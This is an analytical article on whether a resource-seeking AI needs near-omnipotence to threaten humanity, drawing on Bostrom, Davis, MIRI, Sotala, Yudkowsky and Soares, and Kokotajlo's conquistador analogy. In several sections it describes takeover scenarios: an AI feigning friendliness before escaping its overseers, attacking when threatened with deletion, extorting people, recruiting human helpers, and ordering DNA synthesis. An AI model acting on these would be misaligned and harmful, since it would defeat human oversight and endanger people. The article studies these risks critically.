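# Whether a resource-seeking AI must be nearly omnipotent before it can threaten humanity

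## The argument about resource-seeking AI and the objection that it assumes omnipotence

Many arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe rest on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the claim that intelligent agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it will usually do better with more money, computers, energy and influence, and it can do nothing once someone has switched it off. An AI far more able than people could therefore end up taking what they need to live, even if it neither hated them nor wished to rule them.

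In the omnipotence objection, critics reply that such an AI is catastrophic only if we assume it has nearly unlimited power. A real AI would start with a limited budget and somebody else's computers, and people could refuse to help it. Nearly everyone accepts that resources are useful, but they disagree about how much power an AI would need before its pursuit of resources became dangerous, and whether it could gain that much from a small start.

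### From paperclips to human defeat

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It describes a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, because a well-meaning team made a big mistake when designing its goal system. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The silliness of the goal matters because Bostrom's point was that great intelligence need not come with sensible aims.

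The reasoning has four steps:

1. An AI has a resource-seeking goal, meaning a goal that it can serve better by acquiring more money, computers, energy, materials or influence.
2. The AI therefore has a reason to acquire those things, even if it places no value on them for their own sake.
3. People already depend on much of what is within reach and will defend it, so the AI's plans collide with theirs.
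4. The AI wins, and humanity loses its resources, its control over the future or its existence.

Resource-seeking goals are more common than the paperclip example suggests. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considered an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to verify that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to verify this again. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking costs the agent nothing it cares about and it has nothing better to do, it carries on, and keeps acquiring whatever the checks require. (This is a point about an idealised agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value. A system that settled for "good enough" would stop.)

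Bostrom calls a means instrumentally convergent if having it would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different circumstances, so that one can expect many intelligent agents to pursue it. His list contains self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent doesn't need a human-like craving for these things to pursue them. Bostrom remarked that people have no inner drive to file tax returns, yet filing them is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else.

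Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, wrote that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics, would want to use the resources people depend on for its own ends. It would also see people as a threat to its plans, because it would recognise that they object. In the 2012 paper, the AI turns on humanity if it expects to get more of what it wants by destroying people than by continuing to cooperate with them. Popular versions of the argument tend to drop this condition. Whether it holds depends on how much the AI would lose in a fight, and so on how powerful it already is.

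Muehlhauser and Bostrom's argument that AI could defeat humanity relied on rapid growth, which they said could happen in two ways. If hardware gets cheaper for many years before the software for general intelligence arrives, there may already be enough computers to run more AIs than there are humans. They called this a computing overhang. An AI that is as good as its designers at designing AI could also improve itself, and the improved version could improve itself further. Such an AI might quickly surpass humanity in harvesting resources, manufacturing, science, social skill and strategy. People might then be no better able to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are to negotiate with people.

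In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), the philosopher Gregor Betz reconstructed the argument of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* premise by premise. He listed instrumental convergence separately from a premise labelled "Superpower", which states that an early superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth, humans included, under its control. Having a reason to take resources and being able to take them are different assumptions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A program with every reason to acquire computers but no way of getting one would harm nobody. The omnipotence objection is directed at the "Superpower" premise.

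### Capability, resources and power

Much of the disagreement comes from using "intelligence" and "power" in several senses. Here, capability is what a system can do with given resources. Initial resources are the computers, money, access and human help a system has when it begins to pursue its goal. Power is the ability to get results against opposition, and it depends on capability, resources and the strength of the opponents. A model on an isolated machine is as capable as the same model with access to a company's bank accounts, but it has far less power.

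*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a forum post from the time of the original debate, draws nearly the same distinction between resources, such as hardware, speed, money, knowledge and physical manipulators, and abilities, such as strategising, hacking, persuasion and research. It suggests that the useful questions are which resources imply which abilities and which abilities then bring in further resources. Bootstrapping is the process in which an agent repeatedly uses its present capability and resources to gain more of both. The starting threshold is the least an agent must already have before it can make its first gain.

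A thought experiment from an online reading group illustrates these terms. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, a participant imagined an AI that trades shares so well that it gathers trillions of dollars. Its skill at trading is its capability. The brokerage account and opening stake are its initial resources, and any minimum deposit the broker requires is part of the start-up cost. Reinvesting the profits in more trades and better data is bootstrapping. Whether the trillions amount to power is less clear, because money in an account is a claim that other people can stop honouring. Another participant replied that the world would permanently shut down the stock markets before tolerating that much dominance by a single actor.

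Bostrom measured power against opposition too. According to the *Superintelligence 8* guide, abilities such as hacking or strategising count as "superpowers" in his takeover scenario only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. An early AI system, by contrast, can plan and act on its own but could not defeat organised human opposition. Most of the disagreement is about whether any system could get from that early stage to a decisive strategic advantage.

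### Davis on "virtual omnipotence"

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised the objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of *Superintelligence*. He praised the book's survey of possible routes to machine intelligence but listed several assumptions that he considered serious flaws, two of which directly concern power.

One assumption Davis questioned is that a large gain in intelligence necessarily brings a correspondingly large gain in power. On his account, Bostrom had argued from the human case, in which a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity led to a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis replied that brains had grown by much more than that before humans appeared, with no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to stand to humans as a human stands to a mouse. Davis asked whether the relation might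 be more like that between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have enormously larger brains than mice but do not govern them.

The other assumption is that great intelligence entails "virtual omnipotence". Davis wrote that in Bostrom's scenarios there seems to be essentially no limit to what a superintelligence could do simply by virtue of its intelligence. It very quickly develops technology and powers of manipulation beyond anything that existed before, and it has no trouble outwitting all eight billion humans, even if they work together to avoid slavery or extinction. Davis found the same belief in the book's hopes for superintelligence, which include virtually eliminating the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and ending wars and technology races.

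Davis's elephant example raises a good question but is rather weak evidence. Davis observed a paragraph earlier that nobody has a useful measure or even a definition of intelligence across animals. Brain size then has to stand in for intelligence, and the resulting uncertainty weakens Bostrom's mouse example about as much as Davis's elephant. A participant in the reading group offered what seems a better version of the worry. The participant argued that changes in human intelligence cannot account for the huge rise in human abilities over the last 20,000 years, so most modern power must come from accumulated culture, knowledge and technology. This only partly supports Davis, because an AI trained on human writing would start with much of that knowledge, though not the tools.

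*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* says that, on omnipotence, Davis represented Bostrom fairly but did not explain why Bostrom was wrong. It suggests a possible reason, which is that no government or corporation has ever taken over the entire world, and this hints at an upper limit on what one system can acquire. It then quotes Bostrom's answer that human organisations lose the benefits of size to bureaucracy and to members whose interests diverge from those of the whole, while an AI might avoid some of these losses because its parts need not have preferences of their own. This answer addresses one limit on growth but not others, such as other people's armies.

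Davis wrote that a general artificial intelligence is "certainly" potentially dangerous. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs in charge of the power grid and nuclear weapons, and warned against writing any program that operates as though it may use the world's resources without limit. He also had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. These precautions would be pointless if only an omnipotent machine could do serious damage.

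### Mueller on calculating intelligence, and the material obstacles

A decade later Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took up the link between intelligence and power again. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), which introduced the white-paper version of his argument, lists three linked fallacies in scenarios of human extinction. They concern the idea of general machine intelligence, attributing human-like goals and self-preservation to machines, and the power that superior calculating intelligence supposedly confers.

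The *Journal of Cyber Policy* later published Mueller's argument as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle describes the idea as an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. The fallacy about calculating intelligence is the one that bears on omnipotence, because skill at calculation differs from control of the physical world.

An AI that calculates superbly would still face obstacles. It would need robots, factories or willing people to build anything, and these run on energy that somebody else generates and can cut off. Buying a large share of the world's chips or steel would drive up their price, and an AI without money would have to earn, borrow or steal it. Other AIs, with different goals or owners, would compete for the same resources and might side with the people defending them. Some problems also take too many computational steps for any machine to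 solve.

These obstacles are ordinary frictions that don't involve infinity, so the objection is stronger than the word "omnipotence" suggests and could hold even against an AI with moderate ambitions. But they matter at different stages. An early AI system that rents a few servers pays the market price like anyone else and has to find the money, while rising prices become a problem once an AI is already large. The list also omits the size of each obstacle. Companies and states face all of them, and some still grow very big, so an obstacle counts against a takeover only once someone has shown roughly how large it is.

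Bostrom had already conceded a fair amount of this in 2012. He wrote that agents may often find that acquiring resources isn't worth the investment if they lack the technology to do so easily or to turn raw resources into useful infrastructure, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. An AI's power therefore affects whether it has much reason to start a conflict over resources, as well as whether it could win one. A weak AI with a paperclip goal may do best by making paperclips for its employer while taking small gains that require little effort, such as a bigger budget or another server.

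### The reply to Davis, and what Bostrom wrote

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, published *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to Davis. Its main response is to deny that anyone had claimed an AI would be omnipotent. People have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees because of their intelligence and accumulated knowledge, even though there is plenty that people cannot do. An AI could have a similar advantage over humanity without being "magical or all-powerful".

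The logic is right, because the power needed to beat a given opponent is finite. But the chimpanzee comparison does not show that an AI could gain enough power to beat people. To argue that it could, MIRI relied mainly on speed. It quoted Bostrom's estimate that a speedup of at least a millionfold over human brains is physically possible. AIs doing science at that speed could complete about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 250,000 years in three months.

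Davis had anticipated the appeal to speed. He wrote that running faster only saves time, because a machine can do anything that one ten times as fast can do if it has ten times as long. This is true of a machine working alone with no deadline, but in a contest the slower side does not get the extra time. The forum post makes the same point with a company that obtains a potion to make its employees work ten times faster. Its author thought the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it.

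MIRI granted in a note, however, that thinking is only part of the work. If a scientific breakthrough first requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may limit an AI more than its speed of thought does, and people would then find it easier to monitor and regulate the AI's progress. This objection about material obstacles also applies to another of MIRI's examples, that a person sent a thousand years into the past with all the 21st-century knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably reach dominant levels of wealth and power. The traveller starts with a large stock of resources, while an AI near the beginning of its rise has the knowledge but not the resources.

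MIRI also proposed replacing Davis's question about whether more intelligence always brings more power. It suggested asking whether the first superintelligence will come from self-improving systems, how much each improvement will help produce further ones, whether the process will accelerate or repeatedly stall, whether gains in a skill like programming will spread to strategy and hacking, and how fast all this would happen. These are good questions about capability, but they cover electricity, chips and money only indirectly, in that a shortage of these might cause a stall.

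Bostrom's texts partly support both sides of the dispute over whether he assumed omnipotence. The 2003 paper comes close to what Davis described: the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" have no rival, could achieve "almost any possible outcome", and could defeat every effort to keep it from its top goal. The 2014 book is more guarded. MIRI quoted a passage in which Bostrom wrote down an equation under which intelligence rises rapidly to infinity, then added that the equation's assumptions would fail at the latest as the system approached the physical limits of information processing. His takeover scenario also includes a stage of covert preparation, which an omnipotent agent would not need. In the summary given by *Superintelligence 8*, the AI works out its strategy, pretends to be friendly in the meantime, and breaks free of its human overseers if it has to.

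But that stage comes after the intelligence explosion. The AI in hiding has few resources but immense capability, and may already be better than the rest of civilisation at research, strategy and persuasion. Davis was therefore right that the scenario assumes something enormous, but it assumes capability, from which Bostrom then derived the resources. Bostrom did not think that so much capability was strictly necessary, and argued that an agent facing no opposition could start the same process with quite modest abilities. An objection that deals only with resources does not refute his derivation, while a defence that deals only with capability assumes that energy, money and machines will follow.

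### Four things "omnipotence" could mean

The word has covered at least four different amounts of power:

- **Unlimited physical power**: the ability to do anything at all, free of limits on energy, matter, speed and computation.
- **Power to defeat humanity**: the ability to prevail over all organised human opposition, which amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.
- **Power to cause mass harm**: the ability to kill or ruin very large numbers of people, whether or not the AI survives the response.
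- **Power to make the next gain**: the ability to cover the start-up cost and finish one round of effort with more capability or resources than before.

Davis conflated unlimited power with the power to defeat humanity when he moved from "essentially no limit" to outwitting eight billion people. Outwitting eight billion people is a colossal task, but a finite one. It is also the hardest version of the task, because it assumes that everyone unites against the AI. Eight billion people have never united on anything, and an AI could recruit some of them, with or without their knowledge. However, the defenders would have AIs of their own. The power an AI needs to defeat humanity therefore depends on how well people coordinate and what tools they have.

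The original argument ends in human extinction or permanent loss of control, so it does require that the AI eventually have the power to defeat humanity. But an AI that starts with few resources doesn't need to be omnipotent at the outset. It needs only enough power to make its next gain, and the same is true at each later stage, on a larger scale. The argument therefore depends on the claim that these gains continue until the AI is more powerful than its opponents, without stalling for lack of money or energy and without people noticing and intervening. Showing that an AI can make a single gain proves very little of this argument.

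The extinction argument does not require an AI to cause a lesser catastrophe, and such a catastrophe would not confirm the argument. Suppose a paperclip-making AI wrecked a regional power grid while trying to divert electricity, and engineers then shut it down. People would have suffered a catastrophe even though the AI failed. That would still matter a great deal to anyone concerned about more than extinction, and Davis's precautions about power grids and nuclear weapons make most sense as protection against harm on this scale.

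Physics rules out unlimited power, and nobody in this debate holds otherwise. Even in Bostrom's most extravagant scenario, the AI's infrastructure expands at some fraction of the speed of light and stops once the expansion of the universe has carried the remaining matter out of reach. But physical limits would guarantee people's safety only if the most power that physics allows any agent were less than the power needed to defeat humanity, and a finite maximum could still be more than enough. (Treating power as a single number is a simplification, of the kind that Davis disliked in Bostrom's equations, but the argument does not depend on it.) Humans dominate chimpanzees while operating far below any physical limit, and if Bostrom's estimate is right, the limit on speed of thought alone is at least a million times above the human brain.

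Limits on computation work in a similar way. No machine can forecast a chaotic system indefinitely far ahead or break a well-made cipher by trying every key, so an AI whose plan required either would fail. But its human opponents cannot do these things either, and the AI only has to outperform them to gain a decisive advantage.

*U* is probably greater than *D*, but this does not establish danger, because physics permits many things that nobody has the resources to do. Let *S* be the level of resources and capability an early AI system needs to start growing. The system becomes a threat to humanity as a whole only if it begins with at least *S* and can then grow from *S* to *D* before anyone stops it. A high *S* would keep it from starting. Even if *S* were low, the system could stall before reaching *D* if each gain used more resources than it returned, or if growth provoked opposition faster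 than it added strength. Energy, prices, money and rivals could prevent the system from starting or growing, and these obstacles matter just as much whether or not the debate is framed in terms of "omnipotence".

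## Arguments and historical cases for success with limited power

Several writers have argued that an AI could succeed with far less than unlimited power. Bostrom went furthest, putting the necessary level below what humanity already has, but only for an agent that nobody opposes. Others have considered an AI that faces opponents but has more modest goals, or one that has great intelligence and almost nothing else. Still others have cited historical cases in which small groups defeated larger ones.

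### An agent with no opponents

Bostrom (2014) defined the wise-singleton sustainability threshold in *Cognitive Superpowers*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*. A singleton, in his usage, is a political structure that acts as one and has no external opponents. It is wise if it is patient and careful enough about threats to its existence. A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could eventually colonise and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe.

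Bostrom thought the sustainability threshold was low because an agent without rivals can make up for whatever it lacks. If it is bad at engineering, it can spend a few centuries improving without being overtaken. In his account, an agent below a certain level of capability, such as a species with too few members, soon dies out. Just above that level is a band, which he thought might be rather narrow, where chance determines the outcome. Above the sustainability threshold, the agent almost certainly keeps gaining capability until it reaches an extremely high level.

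Bostrom argued that humanity already meets this standard. A patient singleton with today's technology could postpone dangerous inventions such as synthetic biology and machine intelligence, improve its education and collective decision-making first, and review its options before each step. The delay would add little risk because natural threats to the whole species are small over the time involved. He suggested that people with stone axes and fire perhaps met the standard 20,000 years ago, though he admitted that this was an odd thing to say of people who had no prospect of forming a singleton. On this view, humanity lacks unity and wisdom, not technology. A limited superintelligence would also meet the standard, and in the modern world the only equipment it would need is a screen on which a human accomplice could read its instructions.

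This answers one version of the omnipotence objection, that modest abilities have a natural ceiling and only something godlike could grow past it. But the objection is mostly about opponents, such as Davis's eight billion people, rival AIs and the owners of power stations, and the argument assumes there are none. Without opponents, there is also no deadline. Humans took 20,000 years to get from stone axes to data centres, a pace that would suit a singleton but not a program that somebody could delete within days.

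Bostrom gave competitors as the main reason the speed of AI progress matters. With fast or medium growth, he thought, one project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a later chapter, he remarked that weak agents are easy to control and can do little damage. His threshold therefore describes what a winner could do once its opponents were gone. The power needed to win is a separate question, and the answer changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have brought world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

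### Enough power for a catastrophe

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, asked how much power an AI would need to do terrible damage while it still had opponents. He defined a major strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defined a catastrophe as an event that seriously damages human well-being worldwide and kills at least ten million people. An AI that wiped out much of humanity would have had a major strategic advantage even if it perished in the process.

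An AI could reach this lesser level without being superhuman at everything. Sotala wrote about "crucial capabilities", focusing on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. How good an AI must be at any of these depends on the defences it faces, so it would need less skill in biological warfare if the world were poorly prepared for epidemics. He added that an actor with ordinary human intelligence could start a third world war if it controlled a nuclear power's arsenal.

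The nuclear example shows that omnipotence is unnecessary, but it is poor evidence that few resources would be enough. The commander is dangerous because a state spent decades and a great deal of money building the weapons and put one person in charge of them. An AI in the same position would have inherited the state's resources. Sotala recognized this and listed reasons why people might release an AI or put it in charge of something large: profit, competition, crime, ideology, desperation, or confidence that the system was safe. An AI could also officially remain an adviser to a company that followed all its advice, because the advice had never been wrong and no employee wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

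Sotala's account of when an AI would attack comes from a simple model by Carl Shulman. The full chapter, which appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), gives the condition. Let *P* be the probability that the AI assigns to succeeding, and let EU stand for expected utility, meaning how good the AI expects an outcome to be by its own standards. A rational AI attacks if

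*P* × EU(success) + (1 − *P*) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0 and continued cooperation 40. The AI should then attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 40%. If it learns that its owners plan to delete it next month, cooperation might be worth only 5, and any chance above 5% is enough, even though the AI is no more powerful than before. This is why Sotala thought the level of power at which AIs turn on people could be anywhere from very low to very high.

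Rivals can also push an AI to attack early. An AI that could win after ten years of preparation may strike in year two, despite poor odds, if it expects another AI to move in year three. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems attack for this reason and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The human survivors might then find it harder to coordinate and plan, which would make them more vulnerable to the next AI.

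An AI with only a major advantage could also use threats or extortion to get more resources. Sotala named four circumstances in which this might make sense:

- The AI operates independently and believes that nobody can trace it.
- It has allies who would protect it from retaliation.
- It controls a human organisation that nobody could attack without enormous damage to bystanders.
- Stronger AIs are already causing trouble, and it expects to be too minor to be worth punishing.

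Scarcity deters an AI that depends on the human economy for electricity, because releasing a pandemic or wrecking the power grid would damage its own supply. Sotala argued that an AI becomes more likely to attack if it can choose its targets precisely, if it can rebuild infrastructure, or if so much of the economy is already automated that it no longer needs human workers. An early AI system has few of these advantages. But the deterrent works only if the AI expects to have a future worth protecting and calculates correctly. Sotala listed irrationality as a factor that could make an attack either more or less likely.

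Sotala called his scenarios disjunctive because any one of them would be enough for a disaster, so refuting one leaves the others standing. This is a fair reply to critics who dismiss AI risk because they find the standard story of escape and takeover far-fetched, but having many routes to disaster doesn't make the total probability high. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would total a little under 10%, and his routes are not independent, because every attack among them requires an AI that would fight to achieve its goals. Sotala didn't estimate how likely his scenarios are, and ten million deaths is still a level of harm that very few groups other than states have caused.

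### A superintelligence with an internet connection

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, write that they are "very very sure" a machine superintelligence could beat humanity in a fight, even if it started with fairly limited resources. They argue that it would need an internet connection, through which it could reach people and pay them to do physical work for it. They point out that people have already given money to an AI. The billionaire Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to a language model that had been posting on social media about wanting to rent its own server.

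They concede that a data centre dropped into the year 10,000 BC might have difficulty doing anything. So their superintelligence needs a great many resources, but it doesn't need to own them, because it can use an industrial civilisation that will make and ship things for strangers who pay.

One argument is that knowledge can make up for limited power. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine sending the design of a simple refrigerator back a thousand years. A blacksmith could build it to compress air, cool it with water and let it expand again, and would be surprised when cold air came out. The sender contributes only a drawing, and the smith provides the metal, tools and labour.

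Bostrom's chapter describes an earlier scenario of Yudkowsky's that works the same way. An AI learns to design proteins that do specific jobs, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays or tricks one person into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which builds better machines, which build better ones in turn, until the AI has advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom remarked that steps such as finding a gullible person on the internet require only human intelligence.

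These stories make it plausible that a superintelligence could get started with few resources, since a laboratory's fee and one helper are not hard to get. The later steps are more doubtful. The refrigerator design works because people spent a long time experimenting with gases and the sender has a working refrigerator to copy, whereas nobody would have tested the AI's molecular machine. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the biggest surprises in poorly understood fields, such as biology and the brain, where a smarter mind has the most left to discover. But discoveries in those fields are also likely to need new experiments, which take time, equipment and cooperative people. MIRI's earlier concession about particle accelerators applies here too.

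Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with chess has a similar gap. They write that nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will make, but anyone can predict that it will win. That is true from the normal starting position, where both sides have the same pieces. If Stockfish had to play without its queen and both rooks, a decent club player would beat it. Intelligence can make up for missing resources to some extent, and the disagreement is about whether it could make up for nearly all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the contest to an army of 1825 facing whatever comes through a time portal from 2025, which has the same weakness as MIRI's well-equipped time traveller.

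Some versions of the argument don't require superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, for example, relies on a huge and fast-growing number of human-level systems.

### Three conquests by small forces

Yudkowsky and Soares open their chapter with an Aztec warrior who watches the first Spanish boats arrive and cannot imagine a gun. Daniel Kokotajlo had already used the same period of history to argue that an AI could take over with only a moderate advantage. His essay, AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, is about Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo stressed that he was no historian, and drew his summaries from Wikipedia. They contain these figures:

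| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | 168 soldiers | Usually about a thousand men |
| Opponents | Aztec empire of several million people | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | Far richer and more populous states |
| Technology | Steel armour, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | Much the same | Better ships, armour and cannons, but enemies sometimes had more guns |
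| Local help | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the final assault | A captive emperor, later some Inca generals | Allies won through local conflicts |
| Disease | Smallpox during the war | Plague and civil war before the Spanish arrived | None |
| Time | 1519 to 1521 | 1532 to 1572 | 1506 to 1513 |

Kokotajlo argued that a would-be conqueror can succeed without starting with more power than everyone else combined or growing much faster than they do. He thought technology explained only part of the Europeans' success, because Spanish armour did not make its wearers invulnerable and gunpowder was in short supply. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guessed that the other factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands,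 Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

Cortés's conquest of Mexico best illustrates how someone with few resources can use other people's. He seized the emperor and for a time ruled the capital, Tenochtitlán, through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. After the Aztecs drove him out of the city, he allied with the Tlaxcalans, who were already thinking of rebelling against Aztec rule. By the final assault in 1521, he had won over an army that may have been about as large as the Aztecs' force of 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Only about 1,000 of his soldiers, roughly 1% or less, were Spaniards.

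The Spanish conquistadors were far from omnipotent, but they used limited power to gain more, which is close to the kind of bootstrapping at issue in this debate. Kokotajlo concluded that AI takeover might look less like a war between humans and robots than a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers. The advisers could end up in charge by using the people who obey them against the people who don't, much as the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of their former allies.

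Some of the dates need correcting. The siege of Tenochtitlán did end in 1521, two years after Cortés landed. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor within months, but as Kokotajlo's own summary shows, the Spanish then spent decades suppressing rebellions and fighting one another. Afonso had not completed his plan to control the ocean's trade by 1513, when he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea. He secured Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, only in 1515.

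The claim that the Spanish won by cunning also rests on questionable evidence. Matt Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, that Spanish letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. Writers who present themselves this way are likely to exaggerate their own skill and leave out their allies' strategies. The story could as easily be that the Tlaxcalans, who had their own quarrel with the Aztecs, used 1,000 well-armed foreigners to win it and misjudged what those foreigners would do next.

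### Disease, failures and help from home

Matthew Barnett raised the most serious historical objection in a comment under Kokotajlo's essay. He cited books by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond to argue that historians attribute the conquests in the Americas mainly to Old World diseases, to which the inhabitants had no immunity, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He quoted an account in which Cortés returned to find the Aztec army's chain of command in ruins. In Peru, smallpox had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and most other leaders before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett added that Europeans could not conquer African states until the late 19th century, although many of these states had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas.

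The timing of the epidemics supports Barnett better in Peru than in Mexico. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found his first allies, so disease cannot explain his early successes. It could well explain why the final siege succeeded, even though it killed his allies too. The African comparison is less decisive than it looks because the invaders there were the ones who lacked immunity, and Barnett himself mentions the malaria drug quinine as one reason the later conquests succeeded. Africa shows how hard conquest was when disease favoured the defenders, which leaves open how the Spanish would have done if disease had favoured neither side.

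Afonso's campaign comes closest to answering that, since Kokotajlo found no role for plague or civil war in it. Afonso won, but this one case without an epidemic also produced the smallest gain. He took a set of fortified ports, and the large states inland, which he never tried to conquer, stayed independent.

Kokotajlo at first accepted part of the criticism and limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew the limitation after reading three long history books, and Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk, said that his overall opinion had not changed. The objection still seems to have some force. An epidemic that killed the other side's leaders was a stroke of luck for the Spanish, and an AI could not count on one. (An AI might create one, but it would then need the capability to do so, as in Sotala's scenarios.)

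Another weakness is selection, since Kokotajlo found Afonso by looking for a third success to go with the first two. He denied cherry-picking, arguing that three such successes from one small region in one short period could not be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures. But there were plenty of failures. In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors badly defeated a Spanish expedition to the Yucatán peninsula, and its leader, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, died of his wounds. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, of whom four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. These failures do not refute Kokotajlo's claim that small forces can "occasionally" conquer large parts of the world, but his three cases do not show how often such forces succeed.

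The conquistadors also started with substantial advantages. Kokotajlo noted that their countries sent few reinforcements and that Cortés was acting illegally, but he granted that their claim to represent a great power may have been crucial in getting them an audience. They also brought ships, steel, horses and guns, all produced by European economies, and Cortés sailed from an existing Spanish colony in Cuba. An AI's closest equivalent is the expensive training and hardware it gets from its developer. An escaped AI would keep the training but lose the hardware, whereas Cortés's men kept their swords, could eat local food, and did not rely on equipment in Spain that the Aztecs could have shut down.

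The conquests also don't settle Davis's question about the elephant and the mouse, because everyone involved was human and the Europeans' advantage was not a larger brain. Kokotajlo suggested that an intelligence advantage might give an AI the same benefits that experience gave the conquistadors. He may be right, but that is the point in dispute, and the historical cases can't establish it.

Divisions among the defenders may be the feature of the historical cases that best applies to AI, since some people today would also welcome a capable ally. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes the usual reply, that no single AI will dominate because others will be only slightly weaker and will form coalitions against it. In Mexico, the coalition formed against the Aztecs, the strongest power in the region, and the Spanish joined it. An AI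 that still looked weak might find allies in the same way, by being useful against somebody they feared more. It would have to keep those allies until it no longer needed them, and they could be warned by the example of the Tlaxcalans, who helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs and then came under Spanish rule themselves.

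## Mathematical models of an agent that starts with few resources

The conquistadors landed with ships, steel and horses, so their example doesn't show what an agent with almost nothing could do. Two papers address that question mathematically. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent deciding whether to take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI that starts with no resources and no strength and takes from people, beginning with the weakest. Neither model requires the AI to be omnipotent, but in both it must be able to make its first gain with what it has at the start. This condition matters more to the omnipotence objection than the papers' main results do.

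### Regions, resources and lunches

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modeled a universe divided into *n* regions, each with a state at every time step. The agent picks one action per region per step. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent assigns there, and an action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent starts with a set of resources *R*⁰, which may be empty, and can always do nothing without using resources.

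A strategy specifies the action and the resources for every region at every step. It is feasible if the agent, starting from *R*⁰, has the resources each action requires at the step when it is taken. The agent values only the final state of each region. If *V*ᵢ is the value it places on the final state of region *i*, a strategy is worth *V* = *V*₁ + … + *V*ₙ, and the agent chooses a feasible strategy with the highest *V*. The agent is indifferent to region *i*, where people might live, if *V*ᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

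In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, resources include technologies as well as energy and matter, because having a technology makes new actions possible. A password or a helpful employee could count as a resource for the same reason.

The theorems rely on three definitions:

- A null action yields no resources beyond those the agent put in.
- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that requires some resources *P*, returns everything put in at each step, and produces something new at least once.
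- A free lunch is a cheap lunch with *P* = ∅, so even an agent with nothing can have it.

A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy for the other regions if that strategy leaves *P* unused whenever the lunch requires it. The agent therefore needs *P* to start the lunch.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example of a "cheap lunch" is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first and returns it later. Read strictly, their definition excludes this example, because it requires the energy to come back at each step (unless one step is long enough to include the return). The theorems therefore cover only investments that return their resources within a step, which is less than the example suggests. An agent with few resources has the most trouble with investments that take longer.

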